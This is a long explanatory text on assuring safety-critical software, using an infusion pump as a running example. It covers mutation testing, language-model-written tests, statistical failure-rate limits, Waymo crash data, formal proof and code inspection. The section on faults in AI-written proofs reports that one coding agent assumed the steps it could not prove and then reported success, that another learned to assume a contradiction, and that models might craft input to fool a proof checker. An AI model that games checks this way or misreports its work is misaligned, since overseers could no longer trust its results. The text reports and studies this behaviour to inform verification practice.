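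Google uses mutation testing in much the way those results suggest, although it chose to do so for practical reasons. In *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at the company. Developers who saw mutants wrote more tests, and fewer mutants went uncaught over time. The study also linked mutants to serious faults that Google later fixed, which suggests that developers might have prevented those faults by dealing with the mutants. The study was not randomised, and some of the researchers worked at Google.

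Mutation testing takes much more computing time than measuring coverage. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, and no program can identify all of them, so people may waste time trying to write tests for mutants that no test can catch. Because a mutant is a change to existing code, mutation testing cannot show that a requirement is missing or wrong.

### Tests written by language models

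Developers increasingly ask language models to write tests. A model can produce a test that runs a given line, but it also has to supply the right expected result, which is the oracle problem again. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a systematic review, explains that the expected result has to reflect the intended design and not merely what the code does. The model is often given little besides the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 approaches to generating expected results and found that 60% gave the model the code of the function under test.

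In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models write both the program and the tests. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models. Many had faults that almost any test would reveal, so the researchers kept only 6,066 difficult ones. They then assembled suites of model-written tests that matched the statement coverage, branch coverage or mutant detection of all the available tests combined.

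Those suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, meaning that some input made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. They detected only 1% to 2%. In nearly all the cases where a fault was triggered but not detected, the program gave a wrong answer and the test accepted it. Suites chosen using mutants did hardly better than those chosen using coverage. The researchers suspect that models' mistakes differ from the human mistakes that mutants imitate.

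Detection improved by about 6.6% on average when a model wrote the expected results from the task description without seeing the code. In the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%. The programs were short exercises, and none of the five models was among the strongest available in 2026, so these rates may not apply to other systems.

Tests that accept a fault can also make that fault harder to remove. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied regression tests, which developers rerun to check that later changes have not broken anything. They took 145 past changes to the widely used Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests had missed. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

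Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2% to 5% revealed it by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest either passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary call produce an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

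Common tools make this worse because they keep a generated test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have thrown away every test that revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later changes, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. A developer who corrects the fault will see one of these tests fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

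The experiment used planted faults and assumed that developers accept generated tests without checking them. A developer who reads each expected result could reject many of the bad ones, but checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason to have a model write the tests.

### What to ask for besides the percentage

A reviewer should first find out how the developer measured coverage. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) ran trial checks on three commercial coverage tools and found anomalies in all of them. How a programmer writes a rule can also change the result. If the pump's code first works out "A and B" on one line and combines the answer with C on the next, three tests (TTF, FTT and TFF) give full MC/DC for each line, but no two of them show that the rate alone can decide whether the pump stops.

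The developer should be able to trace each test to a requirement and explain any code that the tests did not run. A list of the mutants that no test caught, with the reason for leaving each one, is also useful. If the product has failed before, the reviewer can ask the developer to put an old fault back and check whether the tests catch it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, likewise recommends trying model-written tests on known faults.

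If a model wrote the tests, the reviewer needs to know whether the model was given the code, who checked the expected results against the specification, and what happened to tests that failed, because a developer who deleted them may have removed evidence of a fault.

Someone should also work out a few expected results without using the written requirements. If a pharmacist did this for the pump, the test at 9.9 millilitres an hour would fail and reveal the unit fault.

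## Estimating a failure rate from testing and use

Coverage measures which code the tests ran, but a hospital also wants to know how often the pump will fail. A developer can estimate this from a long series of tests or from a record of use, as long as the inputs resemble those of real use. Engineers call the frequency of each kind of input the operational profile. A few thousand trials can support a modest claim about the failure rate, but aviation requires rates too low for any practical number of tests to confirm.

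### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs. It then handles any one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n successes in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

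p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 inputs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 inputs. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the numerator becomes 4.6. The same rule applies to hours of operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that it takes 3 million failure-free hours to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one failure per million hours.

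A program with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. The limit is not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero.

### Side effects in drug trials

Drug investigators use the same arithmetic. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the investigators can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

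Most new drugs reach the market with less evidence than this. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) is the European text of ICH E1, a guideline shared by regulators in Europe, Japan and the US. For drugs intended for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, it recommends that developers treat about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the guideline counts this as reasonable assurance that the true rate over a year is no more than 3%, which is 3/n with n = 100.

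For the whole group of 1,500, the limit is 1 in 500. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would have about a 22% chance of harming none of them, and a drug that harms one in 10,000 would have about an 86% chance. Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. The guideline calls for more patients in some cases, for instance if the drug's benefit is small or a similar drug has caused a specific serious harm.

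One heart attack among 1,500 people also proves little, because some patients have heart attacks without the drug. Investigators need a placebo group to estimate the background rate.

### Three million hours for the pump

To support a claim that the infusion pump misses fewer than one required stop per million hours of use, its developer needs 3 million hours of use without a miss. A thousand pumps can accumulate those hours in 125 days.

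| Claimed limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 failure in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If the pumps miss one stop, the developer needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim, or 198 days with 1,000 pumps. This figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of rare events. If m failures are expected, the probability of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74.

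The developer has to choose between these plans in advance. A developer who stops at 3 million hours if there have been no failures, and otherwise continues to 4.7 million, has two chances to pass. A pump with a failure rate of exactly one per million hours would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Medical investigators who look at their results early face the same problem.

Hours are also a rough measure for a function that does nothing most of the time. If a pump has to stop about once in 1,000 hours, 3 million hours include about 3,000 required stops, so the claim amounts to fewer than one missed stop in 1,000. A test rig could run 3,000 stops in a few days, but the result would apply to hospitals only if those stops resembled the ones on the wards.

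### Assumptions behind the calculation

The pump's timing fault, which loses a stop request that arrives while the pump is saving a new rate, shows how much the operational profile matters. If saving takes 5 milliseconds and nurses enter a new rate about once an hour, a rig that sends stop requests at random moments will hit that interval about once in 720,000 requests, so a series of 3,000 will almost certainly miss the fault. In a hospital, however, a new rate above the limit is a reason to stop the pump. If one request in five comes within half a second of a new rate, the pump will lose about one request in 500. That is twice the claimed limit on the failure rate, and about six of 3,000 realistic stops would fail.

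Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the operating record, "not merely similar; but identical". In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. The supplier's record contains no such episodes, so a customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that could not have been predicted from the record. In another case, developers assured assessors that the software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

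A realistic profile has a drawback too, because it seldom includes rare combinations of conditions. The exclusive-or fault appears in only one combination. If that combination occurs once in ten million hours, 3 million hours of use will miss the fault about three times in four, although a single test of that combination would find it. The pump would meet its claimed failure rate despite the fault.

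The trials must also be independent. If 1,000 pumps run the same script, they repeat one trial 1,000 times, because every copy of the software responds the same way. Even with varied inputs, the calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays constant over time. A pump that fills its memory and freezes after 200 days without a restart would pass a 125-day test.

If the developer changes the software midway, the hours recorded before the change were for a different program. Strictly, the count of hours restarts from zero, even if the change fixed a fault.

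Finally, the 3/n limit assumes that somebody notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, a clean record of n hours supports a limit of 6/n instead. They may notice none of the failures caused by the unit fault. The pump's log shows an infusion of 40 milligrams an hour as normal because the written requirement allows it, so 3 million "failure-free" hours could include many infusions that the pharmacist would have wanted the pump to stop.

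The Therac-25's operating record in Tyler would have been weak evidence of safety even if every assumption had held. With 500 treatments and no accident, the upper limit on the accident rate is about one in 170 treatments.

### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failure, one in a billion hours, would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid this problem. They considered a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculated that with 10,000 copies of such a system on test, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

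Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, which was not guaranteed, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

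Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it in light of the evidence. If the assessor has no initial reason to prefer one rate to another, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about 1 in n, and there is only an even chance of getting through another n hours without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the levels of reliability that a developer can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

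Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their strict requirement takes only about 1.3 years. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not help in aviation. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that developers who merely follow a standard will not try to measure reliability even where they could.

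### Adding prior evidence

An assessor who has other evidence, such as a proof or a careful review, needs fewer hours of failure-free operation. Ladkin and Littlewood point to work that combines an operating record with evidence that the program has no faults. The method is conservative because the assessor makes the most pessimistic assumption about whatever this evidence leaves open.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no fault that could cause the failure, and the program then runs for n hours without failing. For the other 10%, the assessor assumes whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. That rate is about one failure in n hours, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause one in the next hour. The chance of a failure in the next hour is therefore at most about 0.04/n, compared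 with 1/n for the assessor who started with no preference.

To reach a chance of one in a billion, the assessor now needs about 39 million failure-free hours instead of a billion. One aircraft in constant use would take about 4,500 years to accumulate them, but a fleet of 1,000 could do so in four and a half years. The weak point is the 90%, which is a judgement about the quality of a proof or review. Testing can refute that judgement by finding a fault, but no feasible amount of testing can confirm it.

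### Several versions of the same program

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing spare components, and some have tried the same with software. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli consider a system with three versions, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

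That calculation is meaningless unless the versions fail independently. Spare components wear out separately, but programmers can make the same mistake, especially on inputs that are hard to handle correctly. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions with that failure rate would both fail on about one input in two million. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed this result.

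Extra versions can still be useful despite these results, because a majority vote can correct a mistake that only one version makes. But multiplying the versions' failure rates together doesn't give a reliable failure rate for the system, and a test with no joint failures doesn't establish that the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and conclude that the system was about 300 times as reliable as it was.

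For the pump, a majority vote among three versions might mask the exclusive-or fault, but all three versions would contain the unit fault because their teams would work from the same wrong requirement.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving them before putting them on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

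Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The table gives Waymo's crash counts, calculated from the differences and percentages the company publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

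| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they assumed no deaths and used a national death rate for all roads.

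Waymo could gather this evidence because human drivers crash often and its cars were already carrying passengers. Driving 271 million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes about 11 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the record would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 3.6 million hours, nearly 300 times higher than aviation's target.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

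The intervals account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. But it counts its own crashes as serious only after it obtains the police report, so a missing report can lower its count.

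Critics also object that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because that average includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses these objections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so car age seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober drivers.

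The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, separately compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. Per million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

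The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and counted only 22% of 736 crash reports. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

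The operational profile also limits the result. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo says its current cities have little or no snowfall. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly over those 271 million miles, and it pools the releases because splitting the record by release would leave too few crashes in each part. The low crash rate is therefore an average over many releases, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown. It cannot show that the next release is safe. Waymo says it judges the safety of each release beforehand and uses the crash record afterwards to check that judgement.

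## Proving software correct

Each test covers one input, so no practical number of tests can confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours. A mathematical proof can cover every input. In formal verification, engineers write the specification as a formula and prove that the program satisfies it, usually with software that checks every step. Medical researchers mostly distrust reasoning from how a treatment works, because many treatments that should have worked did not. Programmers have a better basis for this kind of reasoning because programming languages have exact rules. But hardware and users, such as nurses, do not follow those rules, so a proof has to make assumptions about them.

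### What a proof consists of

A precondition is what must be true before a program runs, and a postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. An engineer proves the program correct by showing that whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end.

Suppose the infusion pump gives an extra dose in pulses of 0.1 millilitres, using this loop:

*While delivered + 0.1 ≤ limit, give one pulse and add 0.1 to delivered.*

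The precondition is that "delivered" is 0 and the limit is not negative. The postcondition is that "delivered" does not exceed the limit. The loop can run any number of times, so the engineer cannot follow every possible run. Instead, she looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is "delivered ≤ limit". It is true at the start, and a pass begins only if another 0.1 would still be within the limit, so it is also true at the end, however many times the loop runs. The proof assumes that each pulse contains 0.1 millilitres, which depends on the motor.

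For larger programs, engineers often write an abstract specification first, such as "after a stop request the pump delivers nothing", then a detailed design, then the code. They prove that each level refines the one above, meaning it does only what the level above permits. Together, these proofs show that the code never makes the pump deliver after a stop request.

Long proofs can contain mistakes too, so engineers write them in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Finding a proof can take a huge search, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from a few logical rules. The assistant's kernel, a program small enough for experts to examine closely, checks these steps. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) warns that the reader must still examine the theorem's statement, because a correct proof of a flawed statement is meaningless.

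### A proof of the pump's stop rule

The formal specification of the stop rule is one line:

*For all A, B and C: stop = (A and B) or C*

The faulty code computes "(A and B) exclusive-or C". To prove it correct, an engineer must show that it agrees with the intended expression for all values of A, B and C. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus pass problems like this to a solver, which searches for values on which the two expressions differ. Here the solver finds the case the four MC/DC tests omitted, in which A, B and C are all true, without the engineer having to think of it.

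The proof does not reveal the unit fault. The engineer copies the limit from the requirement, so the formal specification makes A true when the rate exceeds 10 millilitres an hour. The code makes the same comparison, so the proof succeeds. The proof does not reveal the override fault either, because it treats B as an input and holds whether or not the nurse thought before confirming.

The timing fault depends on how the engineer models the program. Suppose the pump keeps its rate and a stop flag in one record, and the fault happens in this order:

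1. The saving routine copies the record, in which the stop flag is false.
2. A stop request sets the flag to true.
3. The saving routine writes back its copy with the new rate, and the flag is false again.

If the engineer models saving as a single step, the stop request can come only before or after it. The flag stays true in both cases, and the proof succeeds. If she lets the request come between copying and writing, she cannot prove the invariant that the flag stays true until the motor stops, because the third step breaks it. She can find this fault by modelling only the order of events, but to prove that the motor stops within 50 milliseconds, she would also have to model how long each step takes.

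### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly for the processor. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including time spent on new research and tools.

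The main theorem, a refinement, shows that the C code always behaves as the abstract specification permits. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes further proofs that the machine code matches the C and that the kernel enforces its rules on access to data.

In *seL4*, an earlier account of the project, the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The boot code, which starts the machine, makes up the other 1,200 lines of C. The later proof about the machine code removed the need to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that users may still expect the kernel to behave in ways that nobody has stated or proved.

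CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) made it possible to compare CompCert with ordinary compilers by writing Csmith, which generates random C programs. They looked for programs on which compilers disagreed, so they did not need to know the right output in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

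CompCert had bugs too, but they were in its front end, which the proof did not cover. According to a passage that the seL4 project quotes, by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. CompCert is only one program, but the result is unusually good evidence for the value of proof because the researchers ran the same tests on verified and ordinary compilers.

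### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers work together, for instance to store copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers.

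The bugs reported in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim", a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, which they reported to avoid misleading readers. MIT lecture notes titled *Study of correctness of verified systems* give an example of a specification that is too weak because it leaves open whether the system may carry out the same request twice. A pump that met such a specification could give a patient the same dose twice.

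A reviewer who receives a proof as evidence should therefore look at four things.

| What to check | What the reviewer should ask | A fault the proof would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Who compared it with what the users need, and how? | The limit is in the wrong unit |
| Assumptions | What does the proof take for granted about hardware, users and the order of events? | A stop request arrives while the pump is saving a rate |
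| Tools | Which checker, solver and compiler did the developer use, and does the proof still pass on another machine? | The compiler turns correct code into wrong machine code |
| Unverified shell | Which code in the product does the proof not cover? | The keypad driver reads 10.0 as 100 |

The reviewer should also search the proof for steps that the developer assumed instead of proving. Most proof assistants have a command for assuming a step, which is useful during development but leaves the proof incomplete if it is still there at the end.

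### Which tests a proof can replace

Aviation's older standard, DO-178B, stated many of its objectives in terms of tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) reports that applicants who wanted to use a proof had to convince the authority to accept it. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, now sets out how a proof can meet the objectives. It does not require proofs, unlike the top level of the Common Criteria.

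A proof can replace unit tests, which check small pieces of code against detailed requirements. Military Embedded Systems describes how developers do this with SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, and cites earlier experience at Airbus and Dassault Aviation. A proof does not run the code, so structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, cannot show how thorough the proof was. Instead, the developer has to use both review and proof to show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that no requirements are missing, that data do not flow in unintended ways, and that the program has no leftover code.

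A proof about source code does not replace tests of the finished program on its real hardware. Developers who use SPARK keep their integration tests, which run the parts of the program together. They can run these tests once with the preconditions and postconditions switched on and once with them off, since a difference in the output may reveal a compiler error. For the pump, a proof could replace the eight tests of the stop rule, but someone would still have to check that the motor stops.

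The authority must also be able to rely on the proof tools. Qualification is the process of showing that a tool is dependable. NASA noted that developers had rarely qualified proof tools, and between 2014 and 2016 it paid for simulated qualifications to see whether qualifying them was feasible.

### Code and proofs written by language models

For decades the main objection to proof was its cost. Language models are now reducing that cost, but they are also producing much more code to verify. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000, without proving it correct. The usual methods of proof apply to code written by agents because it is ordinary code, but proving properties of the neural network inside a model is a separate and harder problem.

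In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) set the same kind of task for 77 classical algorithms, using equivalent specifications in three languages.

| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| *AlgoVeri* | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

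Models' success rates depend heavily on the language and the tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on an older Dafny benchmark rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), 96% is the share of tasks solved by at least one model, and the best single model solved about 89%. The benchmark provides the program, and the model only adds the missing hints for the verifier.

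Models from 2026 do much better when people have already planned the proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, as in the pump's timing fault. They deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems of a larger proof) and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. After each failed attempt, the model received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. Earlier systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in their own, mostly easier, benchmarks.

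The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut off its internet access and report that, apart from trivial cases, its proofs differ from the originals. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, although versions exist in Coq. But experts had written every definition and statement, and choosing those is a large part of the work.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes a more complete project. The researchers used Claude Code to help prove theorems about xv6, a small teaching operating system not designed for verification. They planned the proof themselves and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the processor model that the proof relies on.

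The savings from using AI to write proofs are hard to measure. Claude took a little over five minutes per Iris lemma on average, while an expert can spend hours or days on a hard one. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that model fees for the seL4 proof would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at $12.60 for each step that needs its own proof. At $200,000 a year, seL4's 25 person-years would cost $5 million, but they included designing and writing the kernel. The fee estimate takes its price per step from other benchmarks and leaves out the cost of people to write the specification.

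### Faults in AI-written proofs and their checkers

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a researcher removed the proofs and had another agent attack the program with random and malformed files. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip if the file's stated content size was far larger than any computer can hold. The code that reads such files had no proofs. As in the older systems, the faults were in the tools and in the unverified code around the verified part.

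In July and August 2026, people also found bugs in Lean's kernel, several of them with the help of language models. Lean (2026) reports one that let people prove any statement, true or false. Someone had used it in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug. In August, Lean fixed a fault that had let another false proof through both checkers. A second checker helps, but as with several versions of one program, nobody can assume that the two fail independently.

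*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes too far in arguing from these bugs that automated proof is a dead end. The false proofs relied on carefully contrived input that an honest engineer would be unlikely to write by accident. A model might write such input, though, if its training rewards it for getting past the checker. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites a coding agent that assumed the steps it could not prove and then reported success. Another model learned to assume a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

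Philipp's own system therefore does not assume that the agents or the solvers are correct. When a solver reports that a program has no counterexample, it must supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small verified program can check. The system found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which Verus relies on. AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications. Philipp warns that a reviewer can approve a wrong specification, which the system will then protect from changes.

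### Checking the specification

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof is valid, but it cannot check that the specification describes what the software should do. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing less than one gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original data. This would also be true of a program that copied the data unchanged, so the theorem does not by itself show that lean-zip compresses anything.

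Models are not yet a reliable source of specifications. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave models problems in plain English and asked for verified Dafny programs. Most of the models solved none, and the best solved about 55% within five attempts, though the test did not include the strongest models of 2026. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that companies building AI verifiers still need someone to write down how an application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

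Proofs that take less work will therefore help most against faults in the code, such as the memory errors that attackers exploit. If the National Research Council committee's ranking of the causes of software failure still holds, most of the remaining work is finding mistakes in the specification.

A solver can help find errors in a specification if someone independently writes a second one. A pharmacist could specify that, without a confirmed override, the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams an hour. The engineer would then add the concentration of the solution and try to prove that her specification guarantees the pharmacist's. The proof would fail, and the solver could return a counterexample, such as a rate of 9.9 millilitres an hour, which her specification permits but the pharmacist's forbids.

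## Code review and independent checking

Tests and proofs check a program against its specification, but a person who reads both may notice a mistake in either. Software teams have relied on such reviews for half a century, at first in long formal meetings and now mostly in short online exchanges about each change. The results depend heavily on who the reviewer is and what they can see. Medical regulators also have people check each other's work, but they give the checkers more power and more of the raw data.

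### Formal inspection

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected designs and code. An inspection team usually had four members: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project.

Each member first studies the material alone, with a checklist of common errors. At the meeting, one member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the design or code aloud and covers every branch at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without discussing solutions, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. Afterwards the author corrects the errors and the moderator checks the corrections. If these corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of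 it again.

Inspection is slow. For operating-system code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At these rates, four people would spend about 59 person-hours inspecting 1,000 lines.

In an application of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and early testing found another 8 per thousand. Nobody found any more in acceptance testing or in the first six months of use, so Fagan credited the inspections with 82% of the errors. In an operating-system project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors. Both figures include only errors eventually found, so the true share may be lower. Fagan warned that his results did not represent every situation.

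### Lighter review of each change

Most teams have since dropped the meeting. A developer submits a change, a tool highlights the lines that differ, and reviewers comment online until someone approves it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million changes at Google, which requires a review of every change. The median change affected 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours.

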